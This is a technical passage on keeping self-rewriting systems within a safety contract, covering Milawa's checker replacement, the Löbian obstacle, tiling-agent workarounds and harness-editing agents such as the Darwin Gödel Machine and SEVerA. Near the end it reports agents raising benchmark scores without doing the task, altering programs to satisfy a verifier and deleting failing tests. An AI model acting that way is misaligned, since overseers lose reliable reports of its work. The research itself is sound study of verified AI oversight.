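Schmidhuber objected to protecting the gate because a fixed component can never get faster. A gate that requires proofs may spend most of its time checking them, so a system that rewrites itself could gain a lot from a better proof checker. But a mistake in the checker is worse than a mistake anywhere else, because a bad checker may accept a false proof about anything that comes later. If the gate lets through a bad control routine instead, it can still reject the next one.

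A single wrong rule in a new proof checker can make every statement provable. In ordinary logic, a prover that has proved B can conclude "A or B", whatever A is. Suppose the new checker also lets the prover go from "A or B" to A. The prover can then get from any theorem to any statement, including the statement that the next checker is sound.

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) shows how to replace a checker without this risk. Davis's theorem prover, Milawa, starts with a very simple checker and replaces it ten times with more capable ones.

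### The SWITCH command

Milawa's kernel determines what counts as proved. According to Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, the kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 define the original checker, proofp. The kernel keeps a list of axioms, a list of proved theorems, a table of known functions, and the name of the current checker. Users give it commands to define a function, verify a theorem, or switch to another checker.

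A Milawa proof is a tree of steps, and proofp accepts only the most basic kinds of step. For example, it has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a prover has to write:

    1.  A or B         already proved
    2.  not-A or A     a basic rule
    3.  B or A         from 1 and 2, by the cut rule

(The cut rule takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" to "B or C". Here C is A.) A user who wants to do this in one step can install a new checker as follows:

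1. Define the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. It takes the same inputs as proofp, and accepts the new step as well as all the old ones. The kernel demands a proof that the function always terminates.
2. Use the current checker to prove the fidelity claim, which is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a proof of the same conclusion that proofp would accept from the same axioms and theorems.
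3. Give the command SWITCH with the name of the new function. The kernel looks for the fidelity claim in its list of theorems. If the claim is there, the kernel uses the new checker from then on, and otherwise it reports an error.

To prove the fidelity claim for our new rule, the user shows that the three lines above can replace every use of it. The kernel doesn't have to write out the longer proof, because the claim is only that one exists. The bad rule that goes from "A or B" to A has no such replacement, so its fidelity claim is false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it.

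We can now write SWITCH as a triple. Call a checker faithful if proofp could prove everything that the checker accepts:

    { the current checker is faithful,
      every stored theorem has a proofp proof,
      and "N is faithful" is a stored theorem }
    SWITCH N
    { N is the current checker,
      the current checker is faithful,
      and every stored theorem has a proofp proof }

The kernel tests only the last line of the precondition. The other two lines are an invariant. They hold at the start, when the current checker is proofp and the list of theorems is empty. Verifying a theorem preserves them, because a faithful checker accepts only what proofp could prove. SWITCH also preserves them if proofp proves only true statements, because "N is faithful" has a proofp proof and must therefore be true.

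That proviso has to come from outside Milawa, because Löb's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove about its own reliability. Davis compares a prover's proof of its own reliability to a person's answer to "Do you ever lie?"

The fidelity claim refers to proofp no matter how many switches there have been, just as we compared every control routine directly with K. The claim also holds for a checker that accepts nothing, which Davis and Myreen call safe but not useful.

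A gap remains because the fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the computer runs a compiled program. Myreen and Davis, in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, quote John Harrison, who built the HOL Light prover, calling the jump from one to the other "a glaring leap of faith". The two-line program has the same problem. Milawa's kernel gives the Lisp system the same definition that it adds to the logic, and doesn't let anyone redefine a function later.

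### Shorter proofs and no new theorems

The contract requires that a new checker prove nothing that proofp could not. Replacing the checker therefore gives the user no new theorems, but it does make proofs shorter.

The savings are large. Davis and Myreen took one moderately difficult theorem, about Milawa's method for evaluating expressions, and built a proof of it for each checker. They number the checkers by level, with proofp as Level 1. Some of the results were:

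| Level | What the level adds | Proof size (millions of memory cells) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the basic rules | ran out of memory | – |
| 2 | simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 6 | splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | simplifying with stored equations | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | all remaining tactics | 27 | 3 minutes |

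The later checkers add no new theorems in principle, but in practice they can handle theorems that the original checker could not. The attempt to build the Level 1 proof failed with more than 25 gigabytes allocated. At Level 11, a single step can apply a sequence of proof-finding tactics, which makes the checker itself a theorem prover.

The order of the levels matters because each checker has to be simple enough for the one before it to verify. The proof for Level 2 could use only basic steps. It involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, although Level 2 adds just 26 rules. Davis and Myreen had seriously doubted they could produce it. A self-rewriting system would face the same limit. Even if a much better checker were available, the system might have to install several intermediate ones first.

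The sequence from Level 1 to Level 11 contains 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and its proof files total 8.4 gigabytes. In the slides for his thesis defence, Davis gave checking times of 13.8, 19.8 and 31.2 hours on three machines. Myreen and Davis later packed the proofs into a single 4-gigabyte file.

None of this requires trusting the program that finds the proofs. Milawa's user interface is deliberately unsound and lets people skip proofs or add any axiom while they work. This does no harm because the kernel checks the finished proofs itself. An AI system that looked for better checkers could be just as unreliable without putting the contract at risk.

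A later checker can be faithful to proofp and still be wrong, though, because proofp itself may be wrong. If proofp had included the false axiom "every number lies between 0 and 10", all ten later checkers could have approved u := 3x while remaining faithful to proofp.

### A proof from outside

In his thesis, Davis argued informally that Milawa's logic was sound and asked readers to inspect the kernel themselves. Readers also had to trust a Common Lisp system, which typically has 15 to 50 megabytes of source code. Davis and Myreen replaced most of this trust with a proof in HOL4, the proof assistant that Myreen had used for his just-in-time compilers. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that the runtime executes the kernel correctly. As part of this, they showed that the kernel's test for SWITCH is enough to keep every installed checker faithful.

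The runtime, Jitawa, is a Lisp system that they built for the purpose, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. It compiles each new checker while Milawa is running, so the proof has to cover machine code that didn't exist when Davis and Myreen wrote it. For this they used Myreen's logic, in which code is part of the state. Their final theorem is itself a Hoare triple:

    { enough memory is available, and the input is
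      Milawa's kernel followed by any commands }
    Jitawa
    { an error message, or a successful run in which
      every formula printed as a theorem is true }

"Any commands" includes any series of SWITCH commands, whether the user is careless or hostile. The triple is for total correctness, so Milawa always stops. However, a runtime that printed an error message and quit immediately would also satisfy the triple. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the whole sequence of proofs on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a leading Common Lisp system.

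The HOL4 proof exposed two minor bugs in the kernel. One was an omission in the initial table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists as axioms. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used either bug to prove something false. But both were also in the printed thesis, and many careful readers had missed them.

The trusted core is now smaller, but several parts of it remain:

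- HOL4 itself, with the software and hardware that ran it.
- The model of the x86 processor. It covers only some instructions, and Myreen had tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly than the 32-bit original.
- A C program of about 200 lines that sets aside memory and starts Jitawa.
- The operating system, which handles input and output and keeps other programs away from Jitawa's memory.
- The definitions in the theorem, such as what it means for a Milawa formula to be true.

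Davis and Myreen estimate the total effort at around four person-years. They expect a mainstream theorem prover to be considerably harder to verify, because Milawa's logic and programming language are unusually simple.

### A checker with stronger axioms

Suppose the new checker has an extra axiom A that proofp can neither prove nor disprove. The new checker accepts a one-line proof of A, but proofp accepts none, so the fidelity claim is false. SWITCH will therefore reject the new checker even if A is true.

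To admit such a checker, the designers would need a different contract, for instance that everything the checker accepts is true. But the old checker is too weak to prove that the new one meets this contract. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore can't prove that its axioms plus A are consistent either, because that would imply that its axioms alone are consistent.

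Proofs about real checkers follow this pattern. Davis and Myreen could prove Milawa sound because HOL4's logic is more expressive than Milawa's. Harrison had a harder task because he was reasoning about HOL Light in its own logic, HOL. According to Davis and Myreen, he used HOL with an extra axiom to prove ordinary HOL consistent, and used ordinary HOL to prove that HOL with one axiom removed is consistent.

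A system can therefore get stronger axioms only from someone outside it who accepts them, and each new axiom enlarges the trusted core. If a result follows from a new axiom A, a more cautious option is often available, because the old checker can usually verify a proof of "A implies the result" instead. The dependence on A is then explicit at the gate, and the gate's designers can decide whether to rely on A.

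### Adding axioms and deleting theorems

Milawa does add axioms as it runs, but only definitions. When a user defines a function, its defining equation becomes an axiom. A bad definition could contradict an existing theorem. For example, f(x) = 1 + f(x) would contradict the theorem that no number equals itself plus one, which Milawa can prove. To prevent this, the kernel requires a proof that the function terminates, and this f does not terminate.

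The kernel also requires each new function to have a new name. Davis and Myreen proved that under these conditions every old theorem stays provable and the enlarged set of axioms still has a consistent meaning. The axiom "every number lies between 0 and 10" doesn't define anything, so Milawa has no command to add it.

Davis's kernel, unlike a Gödel machine, has no command for deleting a theorem. Deleting a theorem cannot make the remaining ones false, but later proofs that cite it will fail until someone proves it again. If the system deletes a fidelity claim before the switch, SWITCH will reject the new checker. These failures are harmless because they only make the gate reject more.

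Deleting theorems becomes dangerous if the gate relies on a theorem being absent. For example, if a gate admits any candidate unless a stored theorem shows that it violates K, deleting the theorem about u := 3x would let that routine in. Requiring a proof that the candidate is good, as SWITCH does, is safer.

Deleting a definition is even riskier. If the system deletes the definition of f and then reuses the name for another function, all the stored theorems about the old f become claims about the new one, and some of those claims may be false.

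### Theorems about code that has changed

The same thing can happen without any deletion. Suppose cell r holds u := 2x, and the prover stores this theorem:

    the routine in cell r sends u = 2x

Later the gate installs u := min(3x, 10), which meets K. The theorem is now stale, meaning it was true when the prover stored it but has since become false. It is still in the list, and a checker like Milawa's accepts any stored theorem as a proof step.

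Suppose a logging component must compute the sensor reading x from the command u, and someone proposes v := u/2 with the postcondition v = x. Using the stale theorem, the gate can prove that v = 2x/2 = x and admit the component. When the reading is 4, the routine sends 10, so the log records 5 instead of 4.

A stale theorem can do much more harm when it contradicts a newer one. From the text of the new routine, the prover can show that a reading of 4 produces the command 10, but the stale theorem gives 8. The prover can then derive 8 = 10, and from that contradiction it can derive anything, including the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts every proof. The system could then install that checker because of an out-of-date fact about a motor.

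A version label prevents the error:

    version 1 of the routine sends u = 2x
    version 2 of the routine sends u = min(3x, 10)

Both theorems stay true permanently, as long as the system never gives two different routines the same label. The state records which version is in cell r. To prove something about the running routine, the prover first has to establish that the current version is 2, and the theorem about version 1 then doesn't apply. The attempted proof of v := u/2 now fails, as it should.

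A time label also works. The theorem "at step 500, the routine in cell r sends u = 2x" will always be true. To use it at step 900, the prover must also show that nothing changed cell r in between. If the gate replaced the routine at step 700, it can't show this. The Gödel machine's state2theorem instruction puts times into its theorems for the same reason. For code, version labels are usually more convenient, because a theorem stays usable as long as its version is in use.

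Even with labels, the prover might finish a proof about version 1 just before the gate installs version 2. Any rewrite that relies on that proof should therefore include "the current version is 1" in its precondition, and the gate should test this immediately before making the change, with no other rewrite allowed in between.

In Milawa, function names serve as version labels. A new checker always has a new name, so theorems about proofp still refer to the same function after the kernel switches checkers. The kernel records the current checker in its own state, outside the logic, so changing that record cannot make a stored theorem false. Davis and Myreen later added a command that runs a function on given inputs and stores the result as a theorem. This is safe because the function's definition never changes.

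Some theorems about the control routine don't need a label. If the gate enforces K on every rewrite, "the routine in cell r meets K" stays true whichever version is there. A component that relies only on commands being between 0 and 10 can keep its proof after a rewrite, but one that relies on u = 2x needs a new proof each time the routine changes.

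## Approving a successor that reasons with the same logic

Milawa can replace its proof checker because the fidelity claim only compares the new checker with the original. A system that chooses its own rewrites may need a stronger claim. Suppose its gate admits a rewrite only with a proof that the rewrite is safe, and the proposed successor has a faster gate that works the same way. The old system can't check the successor's future proofs now because nobody can list them in advance, so the postcondition needs to include the general claim that whatever the successor proves is true.

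Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) pointed out that a consistent system cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same logic. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Research on it is called "tiling agents". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain that a property should repeat from one version of an agent to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor.

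A successor whose every action we could predict would be easy to approve, but a successor is most useful when it can find things its predecessor could not. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares therefore asked how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski and colleagues use "Vingean Principle" for the requirement that a tiling result not depend on predicting what the successor will do.

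### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Because we can encode a proof as a number, T can express the statement "A has a proof in T". We write this statement as □A. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses, □A is a sentence that T can use in its own proofs, whereas "T proves A" is our claim about T from outside. Löb's theorem connects the two:

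    if T proves (□A → A), then T proves A

The implication □A → A means "if A is provable in T, then A is true". Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this implication only when it can already prove A, even though we believe that T proves only truths.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves that □(A → B) implies □A → □B.
- (c) T proves that □A implies □□A.

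It also needs a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences provides one. Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

    1.   L ↔ (□L → A)         the choice of L
    2.   □(L → (□L → A))      from 1, by (a)
    3.   □L → □(□L → A)       from 2, by (b)
    4.   □L → (□□L → □A)      from 3, by (b)
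    5.   □L → □□L             by (c)
    6.   □L → □A              from 4 and 5
    7.   □A → A               the assumption
    8.   □L → A               from 6 and 7
    9.   L                    from 1 and 8
    10.  □L                   from 9, by (a)
    11.  A                    from 8 and 10

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

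### From the theorem to the obstacle

Let Safe(N) mean that the routine N meets the motor contract K. The successor will install N only if it finds a proof of Safe(N) in T. To show that the successor never installs a bad routine, the old system has to prove:

    for every N:   □Safe(N) → Safe(N)

If T proved the general statement, it would also prove the instance for u := 3x, which is □Safe(u := 3x) → Safe(u := 3x). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(u := 3x). But T can also prove that this routine violates K, so it would contradict itself. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the general statement. A successor with a stronger logic is no easier to approve, since it can prove everything that T proves.

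If T is sound, the successor will never find a proof that u := 3x is safe. We can see this from outside, but the old system can't prove it in T, so its gate rejects a good successor. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty, because its target theorem must account for every later rewrite.

The obstacle also affects systems that never rewrite themselves. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own logic. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. A machine may also have a short proof that some enormous proof exists, but be unable to act because the enormous proof is too long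 to write out.

Limiting the successor to short proofs doesn't remove the problem. For a fixed length k, T can in principle show that everything with a proof of at most k symbols is true by checking every string of that length. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100. To avoid the enumeration, T would need one argument that covers all large k, and Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is an obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that if T proves, for all k above some value, that a proof of A with at most k symbols would make A true, then A has such a proof for every k above some threshold. T therefore cannot have such an argument for a false A. Levine lists the required length of the resulting proof of A as an open problem.

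Each way around this obstacle has a drawback. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the work on the obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or conservative.

### Counting down through weaker logics

The old system can approve a successor with a weaker logic. We can build a series of theories, starting from PA:

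PA+1  =  PA    and, for every A, "if PA proves A, then A"
    PA+2  =  PA+1  and, for every A, "if PA+1 proves A, then A"
    PA+3  =  PA+2  and, for every A, "if PA+2 proves A, then A"

Löb's theorem allows this because each theory asserts the soundness only of the one below it. But the supply runs out:

| System | Logic it uses | Strongest logic in this series it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
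| original | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| after rewrite 1 | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| after rewrite 2 | PA+1 | PA |
| after rewrite 3 | PA | none |

The last system can still install ordinary routines by checking a proof for each one, but it can't approve another system that acts on proofs in PA.

This may be good enough for some purposes. If the axioms of PA are true, so are those of every later theory in the series, so designers who accept PA could start a controller at PA+1,000,000. Each rewrite of the gate uses up one level, and proofs about a motor are unlikely to need the lost axioms. However, the system can't use this method to approve a return to its predecessor, which had a stronger logic. The designers would have to justify that return from outside the system.

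### A parameter for the level of trust

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism turns the level into a variable, so that every successor can use the same theory. The theory, T_κ, contains a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number, and has this axiom for every statement A that may mention κ:

    if κ > 0 and T_κ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1)

A system can therefore use a successor's theorem, but only after lowering κ by 1. For example, suppose the safety condition is "the next κ commands stay within bounds", and the old system sends one safe command before handing over to a successor. The successor will act only on a proof in T_κ that the κ commands after the first stay within bounds, and it runs a safe default routine if it finds none.

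If κ = 0, the old system has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the axiom turns the successor's theorem into a guarantee for κ − 1 commands. Adding the first safe command extends the guarantee to κ commands. The old system can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument.

Reasoning from outside T_κ, we can prove by induction that it is sound whatever number κ stands for. When κ = 0, the new axiom adds nothing to PA. If everything T_κ proves is true for κ = n, then the axiom is true for κ = n + 1. The commands therefore stay within bounds for any number of steps, and so forever.

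T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, because all its theorems hold for κ = 0. The system therefore still can't accept an arbitrary theorem from Weaver's assistant without checking the proof. We must also be able to cut off the safety condition after κ steps. This rules out "the motor eventually stops", because no finite run can violate that condition.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in HOL4, the proof assistant that Davis and Myreen used for Milawa. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This let them construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever ordinary HOL proves is true in that model, and they showed how to carry the result back out of the model, which gives "if A is provable, then A". Their version for systems that replace themselves, called model polymorphism, assumes an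 infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Anyone who relies on it has to add those assumptions to the trusted core.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver changed the condition under which the machine may act. Simply letting it act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A solves the problem of the assistant's report, but still leaves the machine unable to act in other cases. It might prove only "A or □A". A is then true if the machine's logic is sound, but the machine may not act because it has proved neither A nor □A. It might also prove that each statement "command n is within bounds" has a proof, without being able to prove that all the commands are within bounds.

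Weaver therefore added a predicate to arithmetic, "A is assertible", meaning roughly that A has a perfect rational justification. One axiom, called capture, goes from A to "A is assertible". Another goes from "A(n) is assertible for every n" to "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". There is no axiom from "A is assertible" back to A. Weaver calls that step release, and adding it would produce a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible":

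1. Suppose L is true. By capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false.
2. With release, L would be true if it were assertible. But L is false, so L is not assertible.
3. That is exactly what L states, so L is true, which contradicts line 1.

Without release, the argument stops after line 1. The logic must also be intuitionistic, like the logic of nested triples, because assuming that every statement is either assertible or not would bring back the problem.

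The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also showed that if the original arithmetic axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetic statement or proves that such a statement is assertible. A designer can therefore let the machine act whenever it proves that A is assertible. A proof of "A or □A" is now enough for the machine to act, because A is assertible either way. The proof about separate commands is also enough, because of the axiom for every n.

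But the machine never derives "the successor is safe" from "it is assertible that the successor is safe". Its designers have to decide that assertibility is enough to act on, and Weaver's theorem justifies that decision only from outside the machine's own reasoning.

### Promising a proof when the successor arrives

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, presents a simpler workaround in a toy problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program and every program in any chain of successors should accept the chocolate.

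Call a program good if every such chain accepts the chocolate. The natural design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. This program can't accept itself as a successor. To prove the program good, T would have to prove that any Y it can prove good is in fact good. Löb's theorem rules this out, because T would then prove every program good, including those that refuse chocolate.

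The post changes the definition:

    good*(X)  =  X accepts the chocolate, and
                 for every Y that X accepts, T proves good*(Y)

The new program accepts Y exactly when T proves good*(Y). For the program to accept itself, T has to prove that the program accepts chocolate, which is plain from its code, and that whenever T proves good*(Y), T proves good*(Y), which is trivially true. The program therefore accepts itself. The definition of good* refers to itself, but only inside a claim about what T proves, which Gödel's method allows.

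The new definition requires only that a proof will exist when each successor arrives, whereas the old one required proof in advance that all future proofs would be right. If T is sound, we can reason about any chain of successors from outside T. The first program accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good*. Because T is sound, the next program is good*, and the same argument applies to each later successor.

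The new program accepts the original program and everything the original would have accepted. It rejects a program that accepts Y based on a proof that good*(Y) is provable. To approve that program, T would have to infer "A is provable" from "it is provable that A is provable", which it can't do in general. The post acknowledges that the idea is at least 13 years old and calls it "brittle" because it works only where the designer can add an extra layer of proof just before a proof search.

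*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives another rule for the same problem. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, and in two steps if it accepts a program that loses in one. Program X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. X accepts the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Any successor it accepts can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. This argument also assumes, from outside PA, that PA is sound.

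For the control system, losing would mean violating K. Either rule could let a gate approve another gate of the same design, provided the designers have already shown that the logic is sound.

### Trusting later probabilities

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) took a different approach, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Levine describes these probabilities as share prices in a market where traders buy and sell shares in statements while a slow process keeps revealing theorems. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no polynomial-time trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

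This leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor kept pricing claims like "this candidate meets K" at 0.5 when its later prices were predictably 0.9. A trader could buy early, sell later, and repeat this with each new candidate. Since the inductor rules out such profits, its current prices eventually have to match its expected later prices. In the limit, if it learns that its future version will assign a claim a probability of 0.9, it assigns the claim about 0.9 now.

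Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inductor never proves that its later judgements are true. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. The inductor may make any finite number of bad judgements first, and Demski and colleagues warn that its early beliefs can be almost anything. A gate deciding on the next rewrite therefore gets no guarantee about it. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

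### When an agent has no reason to modify itself

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would strictly prefer to modify itself. They do not use proofs of safety. Their agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009. For each observation, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

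In UDT 1.0, the agent makes this choice for one observation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has two tries, and on each it must press a red or a green button. It is told which try it is on, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will probably press red on the other try, it does better to press red now. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy, a table of responses to every possible observation, in a single calculation.

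For UDT 1.1, the result is almost immediate. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it behaves the same way and is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes one enormous decision and never has to trust a later one. Their main result, Theorem 3, is therefore about UDT 1.0. It states that for any self-modifying action m,

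    expected utility of m   ≤   expected utility of the best action
                                that modifies nothing

The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as only appearing to modify it, if the agent would give the new response anyway. |
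| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later response to its own best choice as by fixing the best pair of actions now. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best later response, chosen separately, is also part of the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select. |

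The motor example illustrates the proof. When the reading is 1, the agent considers a rewrite that would make it send 10 whenever the reading is 5.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent sends 10 at a reading of 5 anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair, with any non-modifying action now and any response at 5.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best non-modifying action now, given that the agent's response at 5 will be the one from the best pair.
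4. By Action Coordination, that response is the one the UDT 1.0 rule selects at 5.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to follow that rule, so the condition changes nothing. What remains is the value of the best non-modifying action.

This meets the Vingean Principle, because the agent trusts its later choice without knowing what it will be. But Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to breaking the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Suppose sending 10 at a reading of 5 is worth 10 points, but the agent expects to earn only 9.5 because it might miscalculate. It would then prefer a rewrite that fixes the response now, because that would gain it half a point. Any agent with limited computing power could be in this position.

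*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing a gap between the two values, provided the average gap shrinks to zero as the agent keeps learning. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. They expect realistic theorems to keep some limit on self-modification, since an agent can't learn the full consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

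The theorem is also weaker as a postcondition than it may look, because "no strict preference" still allows the agent to modify itself when the options are equally good. Like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, this agent judges everything by its own utility function, so the theorem gives it no reason to respect K unless that function already provides one.

### Does the obstacle matter without proofs?

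Few AI systems wait for a proof before they act, so the Löbian obstacle may not apply to them. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A system that needs only 99.9% confidence in its successor never has to prove that everything the successor concludes is true. Demski and colleagues see this as evidence that much simpler tiling results are possible. On this view, the obstacle comes from an unnatural design, and it is better to try to show that the system as a whole keeps its safety properties under reasonable assumptions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that full certification of a successor is impossible and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period.

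The best argument on the other side is that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the contract, the chance that 1,000 rewrites all preserve it is only about 37%. A commenter on the small tiling result suggested requiring more confidence at each step to keep the total risk low. For instance, allowing a risk of 0.5% for the first rewrite and halving it each time keeps the total below 1%. But by the twentieth rewrite the permitted risk is about 1 in 100 million, and it is hard to see how a system could justify that much confidence without something like a proof. The post's author added that we also need a reason to think the probabilities are sensible on questions of safety.

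Armstrong's point seems decisive on the narrow question. Löb's theorem gives no reason to think that a system that acts on probabilities must refuse good successors. But a designer who wants K to survive thousands of rewrites still has to get the missing evidence, because avoiding the theorem does not supply it.

### Checking each action against a fixed specification

Suppose the designers keep one checker and one contract, and every proposed action must come with its own proof. When the successor proposes a routine N, the gate checks a proof of Safe(N) and then installs N. The gate never uses □Safe(N) → Safe(N), because it has the proof itself. The designers still have to accept that the logic is sound, but only once, from outside.

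A better proof checker can still replace the old one, as in Milawa, because the fidelity claim is only about which proofs exist. Löb's theorem restricts only the step from "provable" to "true", which the kernel never has to prove.

This is probably the best choice for a controller that its designers supervise. But the complete argument for every action has to be in a form the gate can check, even if only the latest checker can handle it in reasonable time. The system can't act if it can show only that a proof exists. It also can't adopt stronger axioms, or a better contract than K, unless its designers intervene.

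The system also can't prove in its own logic that its future rewrites will be safe. Suppose it has to decide whether to leave the motor running overnight, while a successor may replace the routine several times. Its designers can argue from outside that logic that the gate will keep every command within bounds. A system that may act only on its own proofs can't use that argument, so it has to switch the motor off or rule out rewrites until morning.

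## Enforcing contracts on agents that edit the program around a language model

Many self-rewriting systems built so far leave the language model's weights alone and change the program around the model, called the harness. The harness writes the prompts, runs the tools, stores the agent's memory, and determines what happens with each reply. An agent that edits its harness might add a search tool or change the program to request three answers from the model instead of one.

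Contracts are easier to enforce here because the harness is ordinary code, and a prover doesn't have to predict what the model will do. The prover can treat the model as a call that may return anything. The harness can then guarantee a postcondition Q after the call only if Q is true for every possible reply:

    wp(u := model(x), Q)  =  Q is true for every value of u

Suppose the harness asks a model for the motor command. If Q is 0 ≤ u ≤ 10, the weakest precondition is "every number lies between 0 and 10". This is false, so the call on its own isn't safe for any reading. A second line of code makes it safe:

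    u := model(x);   u := min(max(u, 0), 10)

The weakest precondition is now "true", so these two lines satisfy K with any model, including one swapped in later. The harness also has to handle replies that aren't numbers or never arrive, for instance by using a default command. The contract doesn't improve the model's choices, though, so if the model always replies 500, the motor always receives 10.

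### Benchmark scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof of benefit with benchmark scores. They argue that such proofs are impossible in practice, since even a new testing tool might help one model and confuse another. Their system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. At first the archive holds one simple agent, with a command-line tool and a file editor. Agents with high scores and few children are the likeliest picks, but every agent has some chance.
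2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks, which shows whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to 200 tasks.
4. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

As a contract, the last step is very weak:

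    { the child compiles and can still edit code }
    add the child to the archive
    { every agent in the archive can still edit code }

The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests fixes to real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits, but the improved SWE-bench harness also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the improved one. The system sometimes raised a score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

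An agent's score affects its chance of becoming a parent, but a low score doesn't keep it out of the archive. This mattered on SWE-bench, where two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every successor to do at least as well as its predecessor would have rejected both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems in this line of work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole lineage, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its tools while working on a task.

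Zhang and colleagues' argument against proof is about whether a change is beneficial, which depends on the model. A system can still prove that each candidate respects a bound like the one in K while it searches for better scores, because that bound doesn't depend on the model.

### A contract on every model call

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, built a system that does both. A planner, which is itself a language model, writes agent programs. The user supplies a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and the system looks for a program f that solves this problem:

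    maximise     the average score of f on the training examples
    subject to   for every input x:  P(x) implies Q(x, f(x))

Banerjee and colleagues give examples of what happens without the second line. Some agents had to add annotations to a program so that a verifier would accept it, but they changed the program instead. Others deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

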